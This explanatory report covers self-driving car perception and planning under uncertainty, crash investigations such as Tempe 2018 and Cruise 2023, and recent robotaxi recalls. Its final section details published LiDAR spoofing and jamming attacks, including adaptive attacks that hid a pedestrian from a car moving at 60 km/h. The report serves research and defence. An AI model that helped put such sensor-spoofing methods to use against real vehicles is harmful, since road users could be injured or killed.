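# Information, uncertainty and the manipulation of self-driving cars

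## How a self-driving car turns measurements into decisions

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no human input. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades such cars from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the software may do nearly all the driving, but a person has to watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, provided the car stays within the places and conditions its maker designed it for. Level 4 taxis now carry passengers in a number of American cities. Waymo, the market leader, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla started later and announced its first million miles without a supervisor in September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses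 major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

A self-driving car's software relies on imperfect measurements of the street and on guesses about what the sensors cannot reach and what other people will do next. Someone can therefore influence its decisions by sending a sensor a false signal, putting up an object that the software misreads, or exploiting a response that the car is known to give. Manipulation of a self-driving car means deliberately causing it to make a decision that its operator would reject, either through what it senses or through how people know it will respond. Glare or an odd reflection can cause the same wrong decision without anyone intending it, and both cases arise from the way the car normally drives.

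### The processing chain

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk, in light rain. Forty metres ahead, a woman stands at the kerb by a crossing without traffic lights. A van parked beside her hides her legs. The car will reach her in just under three seconds.

A camera records light from the car's surroundings. From the image, software can tell a person from a post, and it can read a sign or the colour of a traffic light, which the other sensors cannot do. The software has to infer distance because a flat image does not contain it, and *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* describes the camera's three-dimensional accuracy as limited for this reason. Cameras also need light and a clear view. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can degrade the system badly.

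LiDAR (light detection and ranging) emits laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that bounces off the woman comes back after about 267 billionths of a second, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives 40 metres. Many such pulses produce a cloud of points with accurate positions but no colour. The points thin out with distance, and *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* notes that far objects may return very few. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that rain and fog reduce LiDAR's range by about 25%. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports that in heavy rain the chance of detecting a distant object falls below one half, and that raindrops close to the sensor can return false echoes.

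Radar sends out radio waves. The echo gives an object's distance and, through the shift in frequency, the speed at which it approaches or recedes. Rain, fog and snow affect radar least. Its picture is coarse, however, so it may not separate the woman from the van beside her, and *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* lists many false positives among radar's weaknesses. A person walking straight across the car's path also barely changes her distance from the car, so the frequency shift reveals little about her walking speed.

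Two other kinds of sensor measure the car's own position and motion. Satellite positioning (GPS and its counterparts, together called GNSS) finds the car's location by timing satellite signals. It is usually accurate to within a few metres under open sky, but tall buildings block or reflect the signals and tunnels cut them off. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal, but the software has to add up their readings to get a position, so their errors add up too. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of 2.5 metres after ten seconds (½ × 0.05 × 10²).

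Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical order in which software turns these measurements into motion. Localization combines the satellite and inertial readings with a detailed map of lanes and kerbs to estimate where the car is. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, point out that cars need this estimate to be accurate to within the width of a lane. At the crossing, for example, a sideways error of one metre leaves the woman's distance from the car unchanged, but it can move her from the pavement into the road on the map.

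Perception turns images, points and echoes into a list of objects, lanes and signs. One entry might be a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and three metres to the right, with a confidence of 0.7. Tracking links this entry to earlier ones to estimate her speed, and briefly keeps her on the list if a passing cyclist hides her. Prediction estimates where she will go over the next several seconds, usually as a few possible paths with a probability for each. The planner compares the car's options (hold the speed, ease off, stop before the crossing) and picks a path and a speed, which control turns into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second. Nebot and Berrio Perez give 36 cycles a second for Tesla's recent software, so at 50 km/h the car moves about 39 centimetres per cycle.

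### Three kinds of uncertainty

The confidence of 0.7 can fall short of certainty for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Measurement uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or poor sensing conditions. Raindrops on the lens blur the woman's outline, and successive estimates of her distance range from 38 to 42 metres. A clean lens or a few more readings would narrow this range, but more training pictures would not.

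Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the software has learned. Suppose the woman is carrying a sheet of plywood that covers her from chin to knee. The image may be perfectly sharp, but the training pictures included almost nothing like it. A common way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and compare their outputs. If five networks each put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.5, their agreement suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If their outputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, the average may still be 0.5, but the spread points to a gap in what they learned. This method can miss gaps shared by networks trained on the same pictures, because those networks can all give the same wrong answer.

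Even when the software has measured the woman's position exactly, her intentions remain uncertain. She may step out or wait, depending partly on whether the car slows down. More data helps to estimate how often people in her situation cross, but it does not show what she will do this time. The software also cannot average the possibilities, because the midpoint between staying on the kerb and crossing the road is standing at the edge of the lane, which is perhaps the least likely outcome.

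### From a detection to the brake

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The numbers here are invented for the arithmetic. Say that on 1% of the car's trips past this spot, someone is standing in the gap beside the van. When a person is there, the detector reports one in 90% of frames; when nobody is there, a shadow or a post still sets it off in 5% of frames. After one detection the probability that a person is present is

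(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%.

The probability is only 15%, even though the detector is right nine times in ten, because empty gaps are so common that their false alarms outnumber the true detections. This surprises most people at first. A second detection in the next frame raises the probability to 77%, using the same formula with 15% as the new starting point. If the next frame had no detection, the probability would instead fall from 15% to about 2%.

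The jump to 77% assumes that errors in the two frames are independent, but often they are not. A shadow that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one a thirtieth of a second later, so the second detection adds almost no evidence. The detection rate also changes with the weather. If rain cuts it from 90% to 50%, a single detection implies only a 9% probability that someone is there, instead of 15%, and a blank frame becomes much weaker evidence that the gap is empty. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* argues that the software should continuously estimate the state of each sensor and include that estimate in the planner's risk calculation, instead of treating a sensor as simply working or broken.

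Now the planner needs a rule for acting. Assume that prediction gives a person in the gap an even chance of stepping out before the car has passed. The probability of a conflict, *p*, is then about 8% after one detection and 38% after two. Braking hard for nothing has a cost, since it throws passengers forward and may bring the car behind into the boot. Waiting one more frame also has a cost if she does step out. Hard braking is the better choice when

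*p* × (cost of waiting) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of needless braking),

and this gives a threshold for *p* equal to the cost of needless braking divided by the sum of both costs. If waiting is nine times as costly, the threshold is 10%, and the car brakes after the second detection. Nine may seem a shockingly low ratio with a life at stake. But at 40 metres the car can wait a frame and still stop easily, because from 50 km/h it needs only about 14 metres of firm braking on a dry road. As it comes closer, waiting costs more and the threshold should fall. At a ratio of nineteen the threshold is 5%, and one detection is enough. Real planners can also ease off early and keep hard braking in reserve, so the single threshold is a simplification.

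Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer people but brake more often for ghost objects. In the invented example, a person is in the gap on 100 of every 10,000 trips past the van. With the threshold at 5%, a car that has two frames in which to respond fails to brake for 10 of those 100 people and brakes needlessly on 495 of the other 9,900 trips. With the threshold at 10%, it fails to brake for 19 people, but the needless stops drop to about 25. (These counts leave out stops for people who were really there but stayed on the kerb.) Better evidence can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5% would still miss 10 people at the lower threshold, but would cut the needless stops from 495 to 99.

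These calculations assume that the error rates are correct. The 5% rate covers false detections from shadows and posts that turn up by chance. If someone causes false detections on purpose, the formula will assign a high probability to an object that isn't there.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

In the modular design described so far, engineers build each stage separately and can inspect what passes between them. If the car fails to stop for the woman at the crossing, they can check whether it left her off the list of objects or predicted that she would stay put. But engineers tune the stages for different goals, such as labelling objects correctly or driving comfortably, and errors can accumulate from one stage to the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that nobody can write rules in advance for every rare situation on a street.

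An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one large network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Developers first train it to copy human drivers, then refine it in simulation with rewards for safe and smooth driving. The threshold from the last few paragraphs becomes implicit in millions of learned weights, where no engineer can simply read it off or change it. Some developers count this as an advantage. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, said the company gave up its explicit, modular approach because "codifying human values was really difficult". The relative weight given to a needless stop and a late one is one such value.

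According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla switched to an end-to-end model in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, and its cars rely on cameras, without LiDAR or radar; version 14 also uses sound. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists the developers Wayve and Waabi as taking the same approach. Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, is also training an end-to-end model, but with five radars and a LiDAR alongside its eleven cameras. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have announced a design in which an end-to-end model drives and a conventional rule-based system takes over when the model's confidence drops.

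Waymo uses a hybrid system. Its sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes software in which one fast component merges the sensor data into objects. Alongside it, a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, contributes general knowledge about the world, for example that a burning vehicle ahead is a reason to turn round even if the lane next to it is free. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, which a separate layer then checks. According to Waymo, the vision-language model is too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging space to drive by itself. The separate check can stop the car from driving into the woman only if she appears in the data it receives.

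The labels exaggerate how much the designs differ. Waymo trains its components jointly, with error signals running back through all of them, and Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has argued that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and does not specify how many modules it has. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly single network. Nearly everything public about these designs comes from companies with a commercial interest in promoting them. Axios observes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the firm with the longest record. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, accepted in *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* that an end-to-end system might drive for a few hours between failures, but argued that safe deployment requires orders of magnitude more and that each further tenfold gain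 is harder than the last. It estimated roughly one hour between failures for a Tesla demonstration. Tesla's million unsupervised miles have made that estimate out of date, though Tesla counted those miles itself and they are a small fraction of Waymo's.

### What an outsider can know

Keeping a design secret also limits the information an attacker can use. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the internals of the target system, such as the weights of its networks and the thresholds in its planner, and can calculate which change to the input will alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to either try different inputs and observe the results, or prepare the attack on a similar system and hope that it works on the target too. Grey-box attacks fall in between. NVIDIA's end-to-end driving model, Alpamayo, is open source, so anyone can study its internals,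 whereas Waymo and Tesla keep theirs closed.

Keeping a system closed protects it only in part. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by two European Union bodies, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues observed that attacks on a car's AI do not necessarily require access to its internal systems. Anyone who watches a crossing for an afternoon can learn when the cars stop. The published research is also limited. Zhang and colleagues assumed a modular car in their analysis of 121 papers and set aside end-to-end and foundation-model designs as unusual, but Tesla's and Waymo's taxis now use designs of those kinds.

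## Error, accident and manipulation

A bystander who sees a self-driving car brake for no apparent reason cannot tell which of several causes is responsible. A sensor may have broken, the software may have misjudged a scene that the sensors recorded correctly, an intruder may have gained access to the car's computers, or someone may have arranged the street to make the car brake. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The most detailed public accounts of how these cars go wrong come from accident investigators, and in the cases they examined nobody was trying to make the software fail.

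### What counts as manipulation

A component fails when it stops doing what its maker specified, such as when a camera goes dark or a program crashes. Cars monitor themselves for such failures. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ranked them in five levels, according to the crash investigation it made public (Cruise, 2024). At the lowest level, the car could finish its day's work before going in for service. At the highest, it had lost its main driving system and stopped in its lane.

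Often a self-driving car makes an error even though every component works. The software does what its designers programmed it to do, or what it learned in training, but that behavior is wrong for the situation on the road. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency. It is harder to detect than a broken part because the car produces no fault code and keeps driving as usual.

Hacking, in the ordinary sense, means getting into the car's computers or the company's servers and changing the software, data or commands. An intruder who sends a command straight to the brakes, for example, bypasses the planner. Someone who manipulates a car leaves its computers alone, and the software processes whatever the sensors pick up as usual. The distinction is less clear for the map. Adding a false kerb to it through the company's servers is hacking, but the planner would treat that kerb much like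 a perception error.

A self-driving car can be manipulated in three ways. A forged satellite signal gives the car false information, which shifts its estimate of its position. A real sign with a sticker on it gives the car true information, which the camera records accurately but the perception system misreads. Someone can also exploit a known response of the planner, and this can work even when perception is entirely right. More training data may reduce misreading, but it does not prevent manipulation by a person who wants the car to recognise him and stop.

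The definition of manipulation refers to a decision that the operator, the company that runs the car, would reject. This has to mean a decision the operator would reject if it knew what was really in the street. If the operator were assumed to know only what the car's data showed, hardly any false signal would count as manipulation, because braking for a convincing ghost object is reasonable on that data.

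### Four test cases

A lorry is carrying a set of traffic lights, upright on its bed, to a road-works site. A self-driving car behind it detects the lights, mistakes them for signals installed above the road, and brakes. The car's operator would reject that decision, but the lorry driver is only making a delivery, so this is an accident in which the software misread true information. If someone drove the same lorry in front of robotaxis to stop them, the images would be identical, but it would be manipulation. An investigator could not tell the two cases apart from the car's logs, because they don't record the driver's intent.

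Someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a stationary robotaxi, and the car stays where it is. It may have misread the cone as standing on the road ahead and treated the lane as closed. Or it may have correctly detected an object touching it and followed a rule to wait for help. A bystander can't tell which happened, and a prankster can keep the car there without knowing. An operator might well keep such a rule and still object to this use of it, so the test has to apply to the car's decision in the particular case, not to the general rule.

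A bluffing pedestrian strides to the edge of the kerb, waits for the car to brake and steps back. The operator wants its cars to brake for people who seem about to cross, but it would have wanted this car to drive on if it had known he would stay put. The bluffer has exploited a known response, whereas a pedestrian who makes the same movements because he honestly changes his mind has manipulated nobody. The definition is harder to apply to a man who really does walk out, trusting the car to stop. The operator would want the car to stop even if it knew all the facts, so a single crossing of this kind falls outside the definition. If he then stands there for ten minutes to hold the car, stopping is still right at every moment, but the operator would reject the ten minutes as a whole. It makes sense to count that as manipulation, because he intended the delay.

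When smoke from a burning building drifts across the road, a self-driving car's LiDAR receives real echoes from the particles and its camera accurately records a grey blur. If the software mistakes the smoke for a wall, the car will brake for an obstacle that isn't there, and if the software ignores the smoke, the car may drive into whatever is behind it. Both are misreadings, but neither is manipulation unless someone released the smoke to affect the car.

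### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with a safety driver at the wheel. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed these last seconds from the car's data:

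| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
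| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The car detected Herzberg early, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian and did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It predicted an object's movement from its label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After each change it had only one position, which is not enough to estimate a speed, so it usually treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for another reading, the software assumed that she would move as such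 an object typically does, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane meant travelling along it. An object labelled "other" had no assumed goal. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere only if it had labelled that person a pedestrian continuously.

Going by the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping from 70 km/h at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, even if the brakes reach full force at once. The car could no longer stop in time, but with the same instant full braking it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

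Two design choices ruled this out. When a hazard called for braking beyond the system's limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the safety driver took over. After that second, the system did not apply maximum braking to reduce the impact if doing so could not prevent the collision. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. It had in effect raised the braking threshold and relied on the safety driver to compensate for late braking.

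The safety driver was looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software controlled the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that braking switched on. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 16 km/h. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed.

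The car reported no sensor or system failure, so the Tempe crash is a case of software misinterpreting accurate information. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber's assessment of its own repair is right, the sensors had supplied enough information to avoid the crash, but the original software did not use it properly.

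### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 30 km/h, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove another six metres with her underneath.

Cruise commissioned two investigations, one by a law firm into its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the crash. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The paper shows that nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. The software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her,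 the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software sent its first braking command half a second after she landed.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Koopman argues that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented it, citing a passage in Exponent's own report. At the speed it was travelling, the robotaxi would have needed a steady deceleration of about 5.2 m/s² to stop within 6.6 metres if its brakes took effect immediately. With a 0.3-second delay, it would have needed 8.3 m/s², which is close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. Whether it could have stopped in time therefore depends heavily on the delay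 assumed.

The cause of the dragging is clearer. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by the location of the impact, which it inferred from tracking data from just before the collision. The pedestrian was low in front of the bumper, where the LiDARs could detect little more than a raised leg, and the data placed her beside the car. The software therefore registered a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it ordered the car to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software drove the car on to find an acceptable place to stop.

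The manoeuvre was supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, that a car should enter when it cannot continue safely. Koopman points out that despite its name, such a condition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Here the car left a stop that was safer than the one it was trying to reach. It stopped again only because the trapped woman's legs made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software, which still had not recognised that she was there, entered the degraded state it used for malfunctions. If the car had not stopped then, it might have dragged her as far as 30 metres.

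Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as broken parts. The crash began with misread information, and the car's programmed response then caused further damage. Someone planning an attack would rely on that response.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, makers report safety defects to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the remedy is a software update installed remotely. The makers write these reports themselves, and Cruise's behaviour after the crash is a reason to read them carefully. The law firm's inquiry found that Cruise staff briefed regulators the next day by playing a video, which in several meetings ran over a faulty connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud.

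Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could stop correctly for a school bus and then drive on too soon. American drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo had also designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation that a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it off while the stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

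NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October prompted by a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, took a harsher view than Waymo did in its filing. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a Waymo car driving past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

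Waymo finished installing its fix in November, but on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody attacked the car, but it acted on false information from a member of the support staff, which suggests that an account of what a car can sense should include the people it consults.

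Another Waymo recall concerned a fault in how cars responded to a hazard they had detected, which better detection alone would not have fixed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down but not stop.

A real car met smoke like that in the test case on 20 June 2026, when an empty robotaxi made by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, came upon heavy smoke hiding a fire scene that no one had yet coned off. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. The car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and reversed out under remote guidance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled the software on all 105 cars involved because it might not detect and respond to heavy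 smoke. Zoox found no similar event in its records.

*Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Reuters, 2026) reported that a week before the recall, NHTSA's head had warned the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. He said developers could not dismiss these situations as rare and unpredictable exceptions, according to Antipov's *Дым? Пожар? Отлично, роботакси едет прямо на таран* (2026). Fires and road closures are ordinary events in a city, and a car may encounter a real one long before anyone thinks of staging one.

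### What an accident proves about an attack

Accident investigators start from a failure and work back to the conditions that led to it. An attacker has to start from the conditions and needs to know how often they produce the failure. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that number doesn't give a failure rate for encounters like Herzberg's, because on most of those trips the cars may not have met anyone crossing in the dark with a bicycle.

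If software fails in one such encounter in a hundred, someone staging them needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), and may have to step in front of a moving car each time. If it fails nine times in ten, one attempt will usually be enough, but a single crash is compatible with either failure rate.

Repeated failures are better evidence. Waymo's cars repeatedly made the same mistake at school buses within weeks of one software release, which suggests that a fairly common scene triggered it. The 12 citations can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how many school buses the cars met. An attacker would also need to find a car that still had the fault. Waymo repaired its whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known event, and Zoox released its update after 25 days. But such repairs should not be relied on too heavily, because in the Austin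 incident in January the car made the same dangerous move through a different chain of events.

How rarely a fault causes crashes on the road is also a poor guide to how dangerous it would be if an attacker exploited it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the company's collision-detection fault could lead to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over 200 million miles, roughly what Waymo has now driven, that would mean between 2 and 20 such crashes. The estimate covers crashes that happen by chance, whereas an attacker would try to create the conditions deliberately. Reproducing the San Francisco crash would require getting a person under the front of a moving car, which is a far-fetched method of attack. Smoke is much easier to produce, but one incident in Las Vegas is not enough to estimate how often a Zoox car with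 the old software would have driven into it. Measuring that would take repeated trials of the same software on a closed track.

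## False signals sent to the sensors

Researchers have repeatedly tested false signals as a way to manipulate self-driving cars, first in laboratories and more recently on closed roads. Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it processes as genuine. This is possible because LiDAR, radar and satellite receivers calculate distance or position from a signal's arrival time or frequency, as if the signal had come from the expected place. A signal from somewhere else goes through the same calculation and produces a reading that looks normal. Jamming is a cruder method that drowns out the genuine signal and leaves the sensor with no usable reading.

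### Ghost objects in LiDAR

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time between pulse and echo, counting 15 centimetres for each billionth of a second. The echo from the pedestrian at the crossing took 267 billionths. If a brighter pulse from another laser arrives after 100 billionths, the LiDAR records a point 15 metres away and may not record her echo. The false pulse changes only the distance, because the direction of each point comes from where the LiDAR was scanning at that instant. To create a ghost car, an attacker therefore needs a correctly timed pulse for each of the many directions the car would fill.

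In the earliest attack, published in 2015, Petit and colleagues relayed the LiDAR's own pulses back to it, according to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020). A relayed pulse always arrives later than a direct echo from the attacker's position would, so the false points could appear only behind the attacker and in the same direction. Two years later, Shin and colleagues avoided this delay. The LiDAR they attacked fired in a regular sequence, so a device that detected one pulse could predict the next and send a false echo early. They produced about ten false points.

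Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, reproduced the timed attack on one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, but their equipment could inject only about 60. They therefore used a white-box attack on the perception software, calculating which few points would make its neural network detect a car. Sun and colleagues injected about 200 points and did not need access to the network's internals. Both attacks relied on a weakness in the network, because neither could imitate the full outline of a car.

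Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, showed that on the VLP-16 an attacker no longer needs such a weakness. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees and drew recognisable cars and people. Single points landed within about 10 centimetres of the chosen position, and the whole shape jittered by about 35 centimetres between frames. But of the seven LiDARs whose results they list for this attack, the VLP-16, which dates from 2016, was the only one on which they could draw a chosen shape. They could not do so even on a slightly later Velodyne model, because it fires two lasers at once and the false points came out in pairs at the same distance.

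### Randomized timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer LiDARs have two features that hinder attackers, although manufacturers added them to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs. The first is randomized timing, which varies the interval between pulses so that an attacker can't predict the next one. A false pulse that is 100 billionths of a second off puts its point 15 metres from where the attacker wanted it. Sato and colleagues measured typical errors from 1.5 metres on one model to 110 metres on another. These errors break up the ghost car into points scattered along the beams.

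The team simulated these errors in a recorded street scene to test how perception software would respond. Five detection networks reported the ghost car in 80% to 100% of cases without randomized timing, and their averages fell to between 16% and 34% with it. The training data made an even larger difference. One network design reported the ghost in 16% of cases when trained on Waymo's public dataset and in 100% when trained on another called nuScenes, however strong the randomization. The nuScenes version reported a car from as few as ten points. The team also counted any detection that even slightly overlapped the ghost's intended place, which favours the attack when a network reports cars too readily. Even so, the benefit of randomized timing depends on the software that receives the points.

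The second feature is a pulse fingerprint. The LiDAR sends its pulses in pairs, varies the gap within each pair, and ignores returns with a different gap. Random firing at one such model, the Hesai XT32, occasionally matched the gap and injected only 113 points. But in the simulations, a ghost car thinned to 100 points still fooled the networks almost as often as the full shape. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more pulses per measurement. Doubling the number of pulses would double the laser power, which may endanger people's eyes, while dividing the same power among more pulses would shorten the LiDAR's range.

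### Hiding real objects

Hiding a real object requires less control than creating a fake one. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses, so nearly every measurement in the affected directions picks up a false return before the real one. The object's points jump to random distances, and its shape is lost. Randomized timing gives limited protection because the flood is present whenever the LiDAR fires. In an outdoor test, Sato and colleagues hid five real cars from the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform, for more than ten seconds. Fingerprinting worked much better than randomized timing, and the same attack removed only about 100 points on the XT32.

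*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack, designed by much of the same group to get past a known defence. The attack uses knowledge of the LiDAR's scan to concentrate the flood on the moments when the LiDAR is scanning the target, so that more pulses match the fingerprint by chance. In tests on stationary LiDARs, within a window wide enough for most road objects, it removed 96% of the points on the XT32 and all of them on a second fingerprinted model, the AT128, where the simple flood had never removed more than about 20%. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres from a stationary XT32 in 98% of measurements over 15 seconds.

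### Trials against moving cars

Aiming at a moving car is hard. At 100 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the beam by 17 centimetres, and the attack has to stay on the LiDAR for many frames in a row. According to the 2025 team, cars in earlier trials had gone no faster than 5 km/h. The team rented a private road and placed a pedestrian two metres to the side of the lane. A person then drove a LiDAR-equipped car towards him at up to 60 km/h while the team attacked it from the roadside, starting about 110 metres away.

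The simple flood, used against a LiDAR with randomized timing, hid the pedestrian in 96% of measurements at 20 to 30 metres and in all of them from 30 to 70 metres. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres even without reaction time, so a car that first detected him at that distance could not stop in time. With no attack, the software had detected him every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the effect at those distances is clear. The percentages pool measurements from only four runs at each speed, so they do not mean that 96 out of 100 passing cars would have failed to detect him.

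In the trial at 60 km/h, the adaptive attack on the fingerprinted AT128 showed no effect at 20 to 30 metres. It was counted as successful in 50% of measurements at that distance, but the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without any attack. Between 50 and 70 metres, the software always detected him without the attack and never with it, which is convincing evidence that the attack can work on a moving fingerprinted LiDAR at a distance.

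| Setting | Study | Target and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Sato and colleagues (2023) | VLP-16, stationary, 2 to 10 m | 6,131 to 6,575 false points |
| Laboratory | Sato and colleagues (2023) | Fingerprinted XT32, stationary | 113 false points |
| Laboratory | Sato and colleagues (2025) | Fingerprinted XT32 and AT128, adaptive attack | 96% and 100% of points removed in a limited window |
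| Simulation | Sato and colleagues (2023) | Ghost car, five networks, no randomized timing | Reported in 80% to 100% of cases |
| Simulation | Sato and colleagues (2023) | The same with randomized timing | Averages of 16% to 34% |
| Closed road | Sato and colleagues (2025) | LiDAR with randomized timing at 60 km/h, pedestrian at 20 to 70 m | Hidden in 96% to 100% of measurements |
| Closed road | Sato and colleagues (2025) | Fingerprinted AT128 at 60 km/h, adaptive attack | Hidden in 100% at 50 to 70 m; no clear effect at 20 to 30 m |
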